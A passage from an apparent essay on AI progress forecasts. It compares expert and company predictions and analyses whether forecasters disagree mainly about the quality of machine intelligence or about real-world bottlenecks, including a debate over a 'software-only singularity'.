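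The panel also answered in April and May, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report. Its experts expected the best time horizon at an 80% success rate to be about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while the survey was still open. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but a weaker reason to adopt the companies' dates for every occupation, because progress has been fastest on tasks that a computer can check.

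### Disagreements about quality and about bottlenecks

Sarma and colleagues found that different definitions explain part of the disagreement among forecasters, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. One way to find out what divides two forecasters is to suppose that they agree exactly on how capable a machine is, and ask whether they would still expect different things to happen.

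This test leaves Cotra's three views unchanged, because she assumes the same AI in all of them, one that can do every scientist's intellectual work. The views differ on how much of progress consists of thinking and how quickly machines could speed up the rest. Most of the dispute between More and Vinge is about the same questions. An old survey of AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues, suggests that experts expect substantial bottlenecks outside the thinking itself. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Bottlenecks cannot explain the entire 69-year gap, since rewording a question about the same milestone moved answers by 10 to 15 years.

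Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed largely about quality. If they had agreed that a few design insights could produce a mind far beyond any human's, Hanson would have had much less reason to expect everyone to advance together. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from MacAskill and Moorhouse on both quality and bottlenecks, but more on bottlenecks. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more about whether useful but weaker systems would come first than about either quality or bottlenecks.

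Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data keep improving their own software until they do about ten years' work in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. They seem to disagree about how much the limited supply of chips and data would slow progress. Kokotajlo also expects AI to stop needing so much data fairly soon, as faster research produces systems that learn flexibly from experience. A machine that learned as much from one example as today's models learn from a thousand would be more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because it would be better at learning, and the shortage of data would no longer hold it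 back.

Many bottlenecks depend on quality in this way. Laboratories could measure this by recording how many experiments and how much computing power AI systems doing research use for each lasting improvement, and comparing that with what people needed for improvements of similar difficulty. If AI only runs the same experiments sooner, its advantage will stop growing once the thinking takes almost no time. If it needs fewer and fewer experiments, the limits that More and Luuk describe will keep loosening as the machines improve.
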